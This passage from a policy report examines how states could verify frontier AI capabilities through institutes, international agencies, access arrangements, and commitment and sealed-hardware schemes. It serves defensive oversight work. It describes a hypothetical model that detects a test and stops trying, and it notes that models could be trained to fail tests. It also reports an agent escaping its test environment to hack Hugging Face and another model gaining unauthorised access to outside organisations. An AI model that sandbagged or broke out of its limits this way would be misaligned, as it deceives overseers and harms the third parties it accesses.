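which is 9.8% for one institute, 5.2% for two and 5.0% for three. The second institute nearly halves the risk, and the third adds almost nothing. To do better, the body would have to pick institutes that work in different ways, which is a practical reason for wanting a Chinese one in the network.

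The OPCW looks for agreement between laboratories because a false report of a chemical weapon could lead to an unjust accusation. An AI testing body would instead need to treat the highest valid score as better evidence of a system's ability than the average. Suppose Country A's institute reports that Heron solves 38 of 100 intrusion tasks, and institutes in two other countries get 41 and 52 on the same tasks. The average is 44, below the agreed threshold of 50, but if the third institute's logs are sound, Heron can solve 52 of the tasks.

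That rule can be unfair to Country A if each institute draws its own tasks, because the highest of three equally good measurements is on average about 0.85 standard errors too high. With 100 tasks each and scores near 50%, chance adds about four points to the result. The body could correct for this by giving the most successful method to all three institutes and running it again on fresh tasks.

### Plans for an AI agency

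Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, has proposed growing an International AI Agency out of the national institutes. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which appeared online in July 2025, sets out five phases:

1. National institutes test the next generation of leading models.
2. They share data and test together through the Network.
3. Governments use the international AI summits to turn their separate rules into common standards.
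4. The agency starts to check whether companies follow the standards, first by comparing their published policies with what testers find, later with remote checks on their chips.
5. The agency tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

Like the IAEA, the agency would also help members use the technology, which would give countries a reason to join. A companion agreement on chips would give them a stronger one, because members would export the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards.

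The Network has done much of the work in the first two phases, though the United States did not take part in its 2025 hacking exercise. The third phase is harder, because governments would have to agree on which abilities are too dangerous and what should happen when a model has them. Belfield's main incentive, the chip agreement, might persuade a country such as the United Arab Emirates, which needs to import chips. It would put little pressure on the two countries whose declarations matter most, because the United States controls much of the chip supply and China is already under export controls.

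Belfield expects an agency of American allies without China, because of general hostility between the US and China, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fear of espionage. Such an agency could make testing among allies more uniform, but China would have no more reason to believe its results than CAISSI's.

Critics have objected that governments don't agree on how dangerous AI is, whereas they roughly agreed about nuclear weapons in 1957, and that an agency can't inspect software the way it inspects uranium. Belfield replies that test results would help settle how dangerous AI is. He also argues that training a leading model takes expensive data centres that use a lot of power and are about as easy to find as enrichment plants. This second reply holds only while training needs that much computing power, and Belfield concedes that better algorithms would weaken the plan. Better algorithms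 would be less of a problem for a body that tests finished models than for one that counts chips, but the testing body would still have to find out which models exist.

A 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues would have an international organisation certify countries. The organisation would check whether Country A's regulator does its job, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities, and might never test Heron itself. Governments would find this easier to accept, but Country B would learn nothing from it about what Heron can do.

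One of the hardest questions about a neutral body is who sees the results. Under the 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence, the United States and China would share a technical body, and both would get everything it learned.

### What independence requires

Companies and American lawmakers are arguing about how to keep domestic testers independent, and much of that debate also applies to testing between countries. The proposed testers, called independent verification organisations, are licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. California and Connecticut passed laws in 2026 to recognise them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends splitting up the powers that could corrupt the system.

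One body would license the testers and check their work, but would do no testing, because it would then be judging its own work. A separately governed fund would collect compulsory fees from AI companies in advance, then choose and pay the tester for each job, so companies could not pick their own. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for ratings of their own securities and could go to another agency if they didn't like the first rating.

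Before starting, the tester would write down the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence it needed. A company that refused to hand something over could offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would make the final decision. The tester could also find the evidence insufficient, so that a company would gain nothing by holding material back. The IAEA did much the same when it declined to draw a conclusion about Iran.

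The company and the licensing body would get the full test record, an arbitrator would get only the parts in dispute, and the public would get a short statement of the result and its limits. For a declaration between states, the tested state and the neutral body might get the full record, while the other parties get the score, the model's fingerprint, the settings and a list of what the testers could not examine.

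Arbitration is the hardest of these ideas to apply to states. An American company has to obey an American court, but no court can make the US or Chinese government hand over a model. A ruling that a government had refused without good reason would still be useful to the other parties.

| Arrangement | Who governs | Who pays | Who can demand a test | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Member states | Member states, which also fund their own laboratories | The inspectors; any member can also ask for an inspection of another | The inspected state and the director-general; the Executive Council if doubts remain |
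| IAEA | Member states, through a board | Member states, which also fund the outside laboratories | The agency, under its agreement with each state | The agency and the state; the board gets the conclusions |
| Belfield's agency | No governing board named | No funder named | The agency, under common standards | National institutes, and probably the public with details removed |
| Kalkar and colleagues' scheme | A licensing body, with a separately governed fund | AI companies, through compulsory fees | Lawmakers, who set the criteria | The company and the licensing body in full; the public in outline |

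The right to demand a test would matter more for AI than it has for chemicals. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can call for a short-notice inspection of another party, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years, partly because a request amounts to a public accusation. AI companies release new models every few months, so a body that waited for an accusation would rarely test. It would be better for the body to test automatically whenever a state declares a new leading model, and to give each party a small yearly quota of extra requests that it does not have to justify.

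### Run the tests or check the testers

A central body with its own laboratory would use one method for every country. A 40% score for an American model would then be roughly comparable to a 40% score for a Chinese one. Allied institutes have found it hard to produce comparable results even on school maths. The body could also restrict access to its secret test tasks to a few dozen people who answer to no national government. But it would have to hire those people away from companies and institutes, and its building would hold material that intelligence services would want.

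The OPCW accredits national laboratories and checks them against each other. A similar system for AI would be quicker to set up, since Britain, Singapore, Japan and others already have institutes with trained staff. If one institute did poor work, the body could suspend it and continue testing with the others. A rival state's scientists could also earn accreditation as testers, which might make it easier for that state to accept the system's results.

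Accreditation is weakest at protecting secrets. Each institute reports to a government, and a government that received Heron's weights or the secret tasks for testing it would be tempted to keep a copy, a temptation with no equivalent for a chemical laboratory. A network of accredited institutes therefore suits open-weight models best, because their weights are already public. Its members could start testing those models immediately. British and American testers, using different short hacking tasks, have already matched GLM-5.2 to the same American model. China might reasonably object that such a network would mostly examine Chinese models.

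For closed models a mixture looks more promising. A small central staff would write the tasks, choose the institutes, send out the control models and compare the logs. National institutes would do the time-consuming work of drawing out what each model can do, on computers that the developer or another host controls. The central staff would repeat a few randomly chosen tests, so that no institute could count on its results going unchecked. The IAEA already works roughly like this. The arrangement breaks the rule of Kalkar and colleagues that whoever licenses testers should not test, but the conflict of interest is smaller when the licensing body does not stand to earn money from the work.

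Kalkar and colleagues also suggest hiding some proficiency tests among ordinary jobs, which the OPCW and the IAEA have in effect tried. They warn that today's evaluators come from a small pool, share social circles with company staff and tend to think alike. If they are right, the shared 5% in the calculation above may be too optimistic.

### Refusal, delay and capture

The IAEA is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) open only civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI body, by contrast, would have to begin with the strongest states. The OPCW is more encouraging, since the United States and Russia both destroyed their declared chemical weapons under its inspection. But both countries had already decided they could do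 without these weapons, and no government has decided this about its best AI.

States might accept a body whose inspectors had fewer powers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may not operate any part of a plant, so they ask the host's staff to do it. The host can object to a question it considers irrelevant, and the inspectors can record the refusal in their report. Under similar rules for AI, Country A's engineers would type the commands while the foreign testers watched the screen. This would protect Heron fairly well, but the testers would depend on engineers who might want them to fail.

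Testing itself can be quick. In the 2003 exercise, the laboratories reported within 14 days of receiving their samples. Bad weather held one shipment overnight in an English port, and missing paperwork held another for three days in Luxembourg, but AI models don't need to be physically shipped. The Mariivka case took 16 weeks from the incident to the report, and much of that time went on visits, interviews and documents, which an AI body would also need. Setting up the institution takes far longer than any test. The IAEA opened in 1957 and agreed its model for modern inspections only in the early 1970s. AI companies would go through dozens of models in that time, which is the best argument for starting with existing institutes.

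A neutral body can also fall under the control of its strongest members. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The IAEA's board reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI body would probably have to make a similar concession to the United States and China, because neither is likely to let smaller states decide how to test its companies' systems.

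Fixed rules limit political influence over testing. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023, but both of its laboratories kept their designation because they kept passing the tests. An AI body could likewise publish its pass marks, and it could choose the institutes for each test by lot so that no director could steer a case to a friendly one. These rules would do more to protect individual results than to protect the choice of what to test, which would remain political.

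### Washington, the UN and the Paris Call

The most immediate obstacle is that the United States does not want global rules for AI. The White House has said so about its dialogue with China, and at Shenzhen in November Trump again spoke against strong regulation, though he favoured "minimum guardrails". CAISSI's mandate includes protecting American technology from foreign regulation.

Supporters of a neutral body can answer that measuring is different from regulating. The American army's laboratory has to meet the OPCW's quality standards and pass its tests only if it wants to analyse the organisation's samples. A body that only reported scores would leave each government free to decide how to respond. That would probably not reassure Washington, because the point of an agreement such as the one between Countries A and B is that somebody must act when a score is above the mark. But if the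 United States ever wanted to know what China's closed models could do, a neutral body might be easier to defend at home than Chinese testers in California.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). In 2023 he supported the idea of an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. A year is enough to agree on principles and perhaps a secretariat, but very little time to accredit laboratories, negotiate access and test anything. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

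Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, a smaller group of six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Under that wording, nobody has the right to demand a test. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

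Still, two of the companies with the strongest closed models have now accepted outside testing in principle, in a document their own government did not join. France and Canada, which both have institutes in the Network, could ask OpenAI and Anthropic to let two or three institutes test the same model under common rules. A small secretariat would choose the testers and compare the logs. That would give a neutral body its first practice on closed American models, though China would not take part and the companies could withdraw at any time.

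## How testers get access to unreleased models

The best American models run on computers that private companies control. An outside institute can test one before release if the company agrees or a law requires it to cooperate. Since June 2026, a foreign institute may also need the US government's permission.

### What each depth of access reveals

Depth of access means how much of a model a tester may use. Heron, the imaginary model from Country A, completed 9 of 100 intrusion tasks through its public service and 24 with its safeguards off.

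A tester limited to ordinary queries can do what a customer can do. This level of access is right for testing how well a model's safeguards work. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, UK AISI was one of several groups that together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). But ordinary queries are a poor way to measure a model's ability, because when a safeguard blocks an attempt, it can look as if the model wasn't capable of the task.

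Testers can measure a model's abilities more accurately with a version that doesn't refuse requests for safety reasons. Companies build safeguards in two layers. Separate programs called classifiers check what goes in and out of the model and block some of it, and a company can switch these off for a single account. The model is also trained to decline certain requests, and removing that habit takes a differently trained version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as the same model with different safeguards, with Fable for general use and Mythos for vetted users. Testing only Fable 5.1 would measure Anthropic's classifiers as much as the model. Results from Mythos might still understate what the model can do, because its safeguards are "more permissive" rather than absent.

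Reading a model's reasoning helps a tester understand why it fails. Many models write out their working before they answer, but companies often show customers only a summary of it. Suppose Heron solves 38 of 100 tasks, and the full text shows that in 12 of its 62 failures it identified the task as a test and stopped trying. If it could have solved all 12, its score would have been 50, the mark that Countries A and B agreed on. A tester who saw only the answers would count those 12 as ordinary failures. The full text is still not a complete record, because a model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down.

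A tester who is allowed to retrain a model can look for abilities that it has but doesn't show. The company can keep the weights and run the training on its own machines, using examples the tester supplies. If 200 examples of intrusion work raise Heron's score from 38 to 55, Heron probably had most of the skill already, because so few examples are unlikely to teach a model to break into networks. If the score doesn't rise, Country A's declaration that Heron is weak becomes more believable, although a longer training run might still have raised it.

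A tester who holds the weights can do all of this without asking the company, and no longer has to trust it to run the agreed version on its servers. The tester can also study the model's internal activity and try methods that the company would refuse to run. Companies have an obvious reason not to hand over the weights. Testing inside sealed hardware might eventually allow some of these checks without giving the tester a copy.

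A company can grant these permissions in any order. For example, it could show a tester the full reasoning but leave the safeguards on, which would help explain Heron's failures without revealing its full ability.

### Britain's lost month

Leading companies have let UK AISI, which Britain founded in 2023, test their closed models before release, although no law requires them to.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. This was the first time the company had left the institute out, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and promised to work with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. The institute did test OpenAI's Astra that week, according to *Anthropic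 did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). OpenAI classifies Astra's hacking ability as "critical", so Britain still had access to at least one dangerous American model.

An explanation came three weeks later, on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes Politico's sources as a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

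The senior official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing them with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg the next day, and that the UK institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had not had access to Anthropic's model.

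The stated reason makes some sense. A model that finds unknown flaws in common software is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them, and each additional group with access adds another possible leak. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, so delay leaves them less prepared. The same argument would justify making any foreign tester wait for any strong model.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, a summary by Butcher (2026), reports that the restored access also covers models from Google DeepMind. The next day Narayan said publicly that the institute would keep testing the most powerful models before release and that he was "very confident" about access to the latest ones. When Bloomberg asked whether the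 arrangement would last, he answered that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

Much of this remains unconfirmed on the American side. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the reversal. The public evidence for it is therefore a newspaper report and a British minister's statement. The October reports also did not give the new terms, so American agencies may still get to test each model first.

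It is also unclear whether the White House request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Butcher describes an order that prompted the decision, whereas Politico describes a request and reports only that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, could not get either company to confirm that it had withheld its models of 22 September from the institute.

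### Two permissions for every model

Britain is one of the United States' closest allies, and Bloomberg calls its institute the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. The institute still lost access to at least one important model, apparently because of a request that had no legal force. It regained access partly because a minister lobbied for it. A smaller country would have less influence in Washington, and a neutral body would have no government to lobby for it.

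A foreign tester who relies on goodwill needs permission from both the company and the company's home government. If each agrees nine times out of ten, independently of the other, the chance that both agree for one model is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If a country's companies release six leading models in a year, the chance that the tester gets access to all six is 0.81⁶, or about 28%. In practice, refusals would be most likely for the strongest models, which are the ones a declaration is supposed to describe.

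Letting the home government test first also delays foreign testers. Under Executive Order 14409, American agencies can have a model for up to 30 days before the company gives it to other trusted partners. A foreign institute that needed three weeks and could start only on day 31 would finish on day 51. The company would have to delay its release until then or let customers use the model before the foreign testers had finished. Testing at the same time as the American agencies would avoid this, but the US government objected to that in September.

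States that wanted reliable declarations could agree in advance not to obstruct testing and set a deadline for access to begin. The tester should also report every refusal to all parties. If Country A had blocked access to the unreleased model Heron, Country B would at least know not to rely on Country A's figures for it.

### The June export directive

The US government can also use export controls to keep foreign testers out. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. This was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

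Anthropic's statement that day described an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model to any foreign person, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so the Commerce Department could in principle have licensed a foreign tester.

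Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the relevant rules count as foreign anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and any organisation not incorporated there. This covers both a Chinese military laboratory and UK AISI, which had been testing Fable's safeguards only weeks before. The requirement applied regardless of country or purpose, so allies got no exemption. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, and it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

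The department loosened the controls on 26 June with a second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to organisations named in an annex. Anthropic described the approved group as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, so foreign testers were probably not on the list. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The administration lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

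Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the directive was justified. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and considered the finding narrow and minor. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it beforehand, according to S&P Global (2026).

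Lawyers doubt that the department has this power over people who only send queries. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, its export control bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export. A bill in Congress would give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't already have it. The department might answer that a rival could send a model huge numbers of queries and train its own model on the replies, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review considers this argument weak because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled programs, even though a determined engineer can sometimes work out the source code from them.

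The legal risk depends on the depth of access. Giving a foreign institute the weights would probably count as an export, while answering its queries arguably would not. Letting the institute retrain the model on the company's own servers would be closer to answering queries, because the institute never receives the weights, but the law on this is unsettled. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued over the directive, but the administration lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the question.

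The threat of another letter may be enough to change what companies do. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* that two White House offices, including the National Cyber Director's, asked OpenAI in late June to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that OpenAI agreed and that its chief executive told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer".

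In July CNBC reported that the American government would have to approve which partners got early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for cyber defence. A White House official replied that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). If CNBC's sources are right, a foreign institute that asks one of these companies for early access would in practice need the American government's approval.

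An agreement between states could solve the export problem by giving accredited testers a standing licence for every model the agreement covers. The licence would be of little use if a minister could cancel it without warning, so the agreement would need to set a notice period and require the tester to tell all parties about any cancellation.

### Europe's power to demand a model

The European Union's AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate general-purpose AI models without relying on developers' goodwill. The office can do this to check whether a developer is following the rules or to investigate systemic risks, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work. It can request access through an API (the interface through which other software sends a model queries) or by other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article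 92*. Companies might dispute whether "other technical means" covers a copy of a model's weights or permission to retrain the model.

The obligations on developers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. A Commission spokesman warned on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

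The AI Office has started with milder measures. According to the European Commission, it calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice". It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that the Commission had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Euronews reported that these went to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient,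 according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It's not clear whether these were the same requests the Office sent in August. There is no public sign that the Office has yet used its power to demand access to a model.

The EU's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. They appear not to cover a model that nobody offers there, or one that a company uses only internally. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to the summer's incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). One likely difficulty is that the OpenAI agent was in a test environment at the time, not on sale to Europeans.

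Mythos 5.1 would test these limits. Anthropic initially offered it only to American organisations, but Fable 5.1 is the same model with stricter safeguards. If Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in Europe, the AI Office could argue that it is entitled to examine the underlying model with the safeguards off. Anthropic could reply that Mythos is a separate product it has not put on the European market. In September the Commission declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen.

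European and American law could also conflict. If the Commerce Department sent another letter like the one in June, a company might face a European fine for refusing access and an American penalty for granting it. The company could avoid both by withdrawing the model from Europe. The EU's influence over a model therefore depends on how much the company wants to sell it there.

Where the EU can get access, it has this power to enforce its own rules, so companies would probably object if it used the results to support a declaration to China. Still, no other foreign tester has a comparable legal right to examine American models. If the United States and China ever accepted a neutral body, Article 92 would be a useful starting point for defining its right of access.

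### What each arrangement could expect to reach

| Model | Self-testing | Joint testing | Neutral body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | The weights, from the day of release | The weights, with a copy for each team | The weights, with a copy for each laboratory it uses |
| Closed | Access with some safeguards off, by agreement or under domestic law | What the company and its home government both allow | What a treaty guarantees, or otherwise the same two permissions |
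| Internal-only | Access only if the home government knows about the model and can persuade or oblige the company | Access only if the home state names the model | Access only if the home state declares the model |

Once an open-weight model has been released, it makes little difference to access whether the tester is a national institute, a joint team or a neutral body. Before release, the model is as hard for an outsider to reach as a closed one, which matters if two states want a warning before a dangerous model becomes public.

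The home institute's advantage is largest with closed models. The Commerce Department's testing centre also works by agreement. In May, when the centre was still called CAISI, Axios described its arrangements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. But the centre is part of the same department that sent the June letter. Its testers have used American models with the companies' outer safeguards switched off. A joint team could reasonably hope for the same access, with the model staying on the company's machines. Permission to retrain the model would be harder to negotiate, and a company would be very unlikely to give its weights to a rival state's testers.

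A neutral body could expect more access than a joint team only if the states had promised it in a treaty. The promise would have to bind companies as well as governments, so each state would need a domestic law requiring its developers to cooperate. The United States has no such law for testing before release.

Internal-only models are the hardest to reach under every arrangement, because an outsider must first find out that they exist. Companies sometimes disclose a little about them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on which unreleased models it covers and discusses a "Model 2" alongside Mythos 5. A neutral body could ask every leading developer for a similar list, with a code name, fingerprint and date for each model. A company could still leave a model off the list. But if the model were discovered later, the omission would be evidence that the company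 had broken the rules, whereas today it could say that nobody had asked.

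## Keeping test questions and model weights secret at once

A test of a closed model has to protect both the tester's questions and the developer's weights. If the tester sends its questions to the developer's servers, the developer can read them, but if the developer sends the model to the tester instead, the tester can keep a copy of the weights. Open-weight models avoid this conflict because their weights are already public.

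In practice, the tester usually lets the company receive its questions. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) knew of no outside tester that had been given a leading model's weights so that it could keep its questions private. Instead, companies promise by contract not to store the questions. That promise may be enough between Anthropic and a British institute, but a Chinese institute would have to believe that neither the company nor the NSA had looked at the questions.

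Researchers have also focused more on protecting the developer's secrets than the tester's. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) criticised several proposals for secure testing because they let the model's owner see the whole test.

### Why testers hide their questions

Some test materials are dangerous. A question about why a laboratory procedure fails, paired with its answer, teaches the reader a little, and 200 such questions chosen by experts would amount to a course. The answer key is usually more dangerous than the questions because it shows which steps are hard and how to get past them.

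Other test materials reveal what a government knows. In 2024 UK AISI said state testers have an advantage because they can build national security information into their evaluations. A hacking test based on real flaws in Country A's power grid would be very realistic, but it would also give Country B a list of flaws to exploit. A detailed question about another country's uranium plant would show that Country A had a source there. The American hacking benchmark is classified, presumably for reasons like these.

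Testers also worry that developers will train on the questions, on purpose or by accident. Xu and colleagues found strong signs of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models they examined, according to Trask and colleagues. Leaked questions usually raise scores, but a developer who knows the tasks could also train a model to fail them, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out.

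An agency can avoid sharing its questions if the company brings the model to the agency. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's warheads, began testing Anthropic's Claude in a top-secret setting in 2024. This works between an American agency and an American company, but rival states need a different arrangement, and there are four main options.

### A shared part and a secret part

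The simplest remedy, which needs no new technology, is for the states to agree on a set of tasks that everyone can read and for each state to keep a secret set of its own. Any government with access to the model can rerun the shared tasks. The secret tasks cover what a state can't publish, and the model can't have learned them from the internet.

The two scores can also expose cheating if both sets come from the same pool. Suppose Country A's testers write 400 intrusion tasks and split them at random into 200 shared and 200 secret ones. Heron solves 62% of the shared tasks and 47% of the secret ones. The standard error of that gap is

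√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.47 × 0.53 / 200) ≈ 0.049,

so the gap of 15 points is about three standard errors. Heron has probably seen the shared tasks, or close copies of them. If the scores were the other way round, somebody might have trained Heron to fail the tasks that foreigners could check.

Country B can't make this comparison on its own, because it has to take Country A's word for the secret score and for the random split. It may be able to check the score on the shared tasks, but it has no evidence for the score on the secret tasks, which it usually cares about more.

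### Sealing the test in advance

Country A can make its secret score more believable by publishing a hash of the test before running it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and changing one comma gives a completely different string. If Country A publishes the hash of a task in March and reveals the task in June, anyone can check that the task has not changed.

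Cryptographers call this a commitment. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment has to be hiding, meaning it leaks nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning nobody can feasibly open it to show different contents. A plain hash isn't hiding if the contents are easy to guess. Country B could hash a million likely exam questions and look for a match. Country A therefore adds a long random number to each file before hashing it, and reveals the number only when it opens the file.

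For a test with 200 tasks, the procedure might be:

1. Country A publishes a commitment to each task and to Heron's weights.
2. It runs the test and publishes a commitment to the log of each task.
3. The two countries pick 20 tasks at random, by a method that neither controls.
4. Country A opens those 20 tasks and their logs. Country B checks them against the commitments, checks that the log shows the same task, and grades the answer again.

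A system called TRUCE already audits the quality of private test sets in a similar way, according to *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026). The system commits to each item and opens the ones that an auditor samples.

Suppose Country A replaced 20 of the 200 tasks with easier or harder ones after publishing the commitments. The chance that at least one of them is among the 20 opened is

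1 − (180 × 179 × … × 161) / (200 × 199 × … × 181) ≈ 0.89.

Opening 27 tasks would raise the chance of catching Country A to about 95%. If it replaced only five tasks, opening 20 would catch it just 41% of the time. The check is weaker when fewer tasks are replaced, but the effect on the score is also smaller. Five tasks can move it by at most 2.5 points, which matters little unless the true score is very close to an agreed threshold.

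Country A would avoid the altered tasks if it chose the 20, and Country B might choose the ones that taught it most about Country A's intelligence. One solution is to select them at random using a public beacon, a service that publishes new random numbers on a schedule. The parties first publish a statement of what they are about to sample, then hash it together with a later number from the beacon and use the result to make the selection. The best-known beacon belongs to NIST, an American government agency, so Beijing might prefer another method. Each country could instead commit to a random number, after which both reveal their numbers and add them together. A country that refused to reveal its number after seeing the other's would have to forfeit the test.

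Hazardous tasks are a serious problem for this remedy, because Country A can't open them. If 40 of the 200 tasks deal with making pathogens and Country A hides all its alterations among those, checking a sample of the other 160 will never reveal one. Opened tasks also can't be reused, so with four declarations a year, Country A would have to replace 80 tasks.

Commitments also can't show that Heron produced the answers in the logs. Country A could generate the logs with a weaker model, or write them itself, and then commit to them.

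### Running the model and the test in a sealed computer

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can close that gap. It is a sealed area of a computer chip that runs code the chip's owner cannot read or change. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. While the TEE is running, the chip encrypts everything in its working memory, so even the company that owns the machine sees only scrambled data. To prove which code ran, the chip signs hashes of the software loaded on it, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let outsiders check the signature.

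Trask and colleagues turn this into a test in which neither side sees the other's secrets:

1. The developer or the tester starts a TEE, usually on rented cloud machines. Whoever starts it can switch it off, but gets no other privilege.
2. Each side asks the chip for its signed hashes and compares them with the software that both have agreed to use.
3. The developer uploads its encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The tester uploads its encrypted questions and grading code.
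4. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. Either may black out lines that contain trade secrets, but a program checks that the hidden lines use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
5. The code runs, and the result goes to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

In 2024, UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, ran the first trial, which involved no real secrets. They asked GPT-2, a small 2019 model that anyone can download, only five biology questions from a public dataset. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), this was practice for a test in which both the model and the questions would have to stay private, and the run took less than two hours.

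*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) added a public record. Its prototype produces a signed statement that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the score, and posts it to a log anyone can read. Users of the model can then check that the version answering them is the one that earned the score. This would be useful to a rival government, because a company could otherwise pass the test with one model and deploy another.

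The prototype was slow and expensive because it ran on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. It produced about two tokens a second, against 202 on a normal AI chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. The researchers also had to compress the model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to fit it into the sealed memory. The compressed version got 51.4% on a general knowledge exam, against 58.9% for the full model, a drop that would suit a state that wanted a low score.

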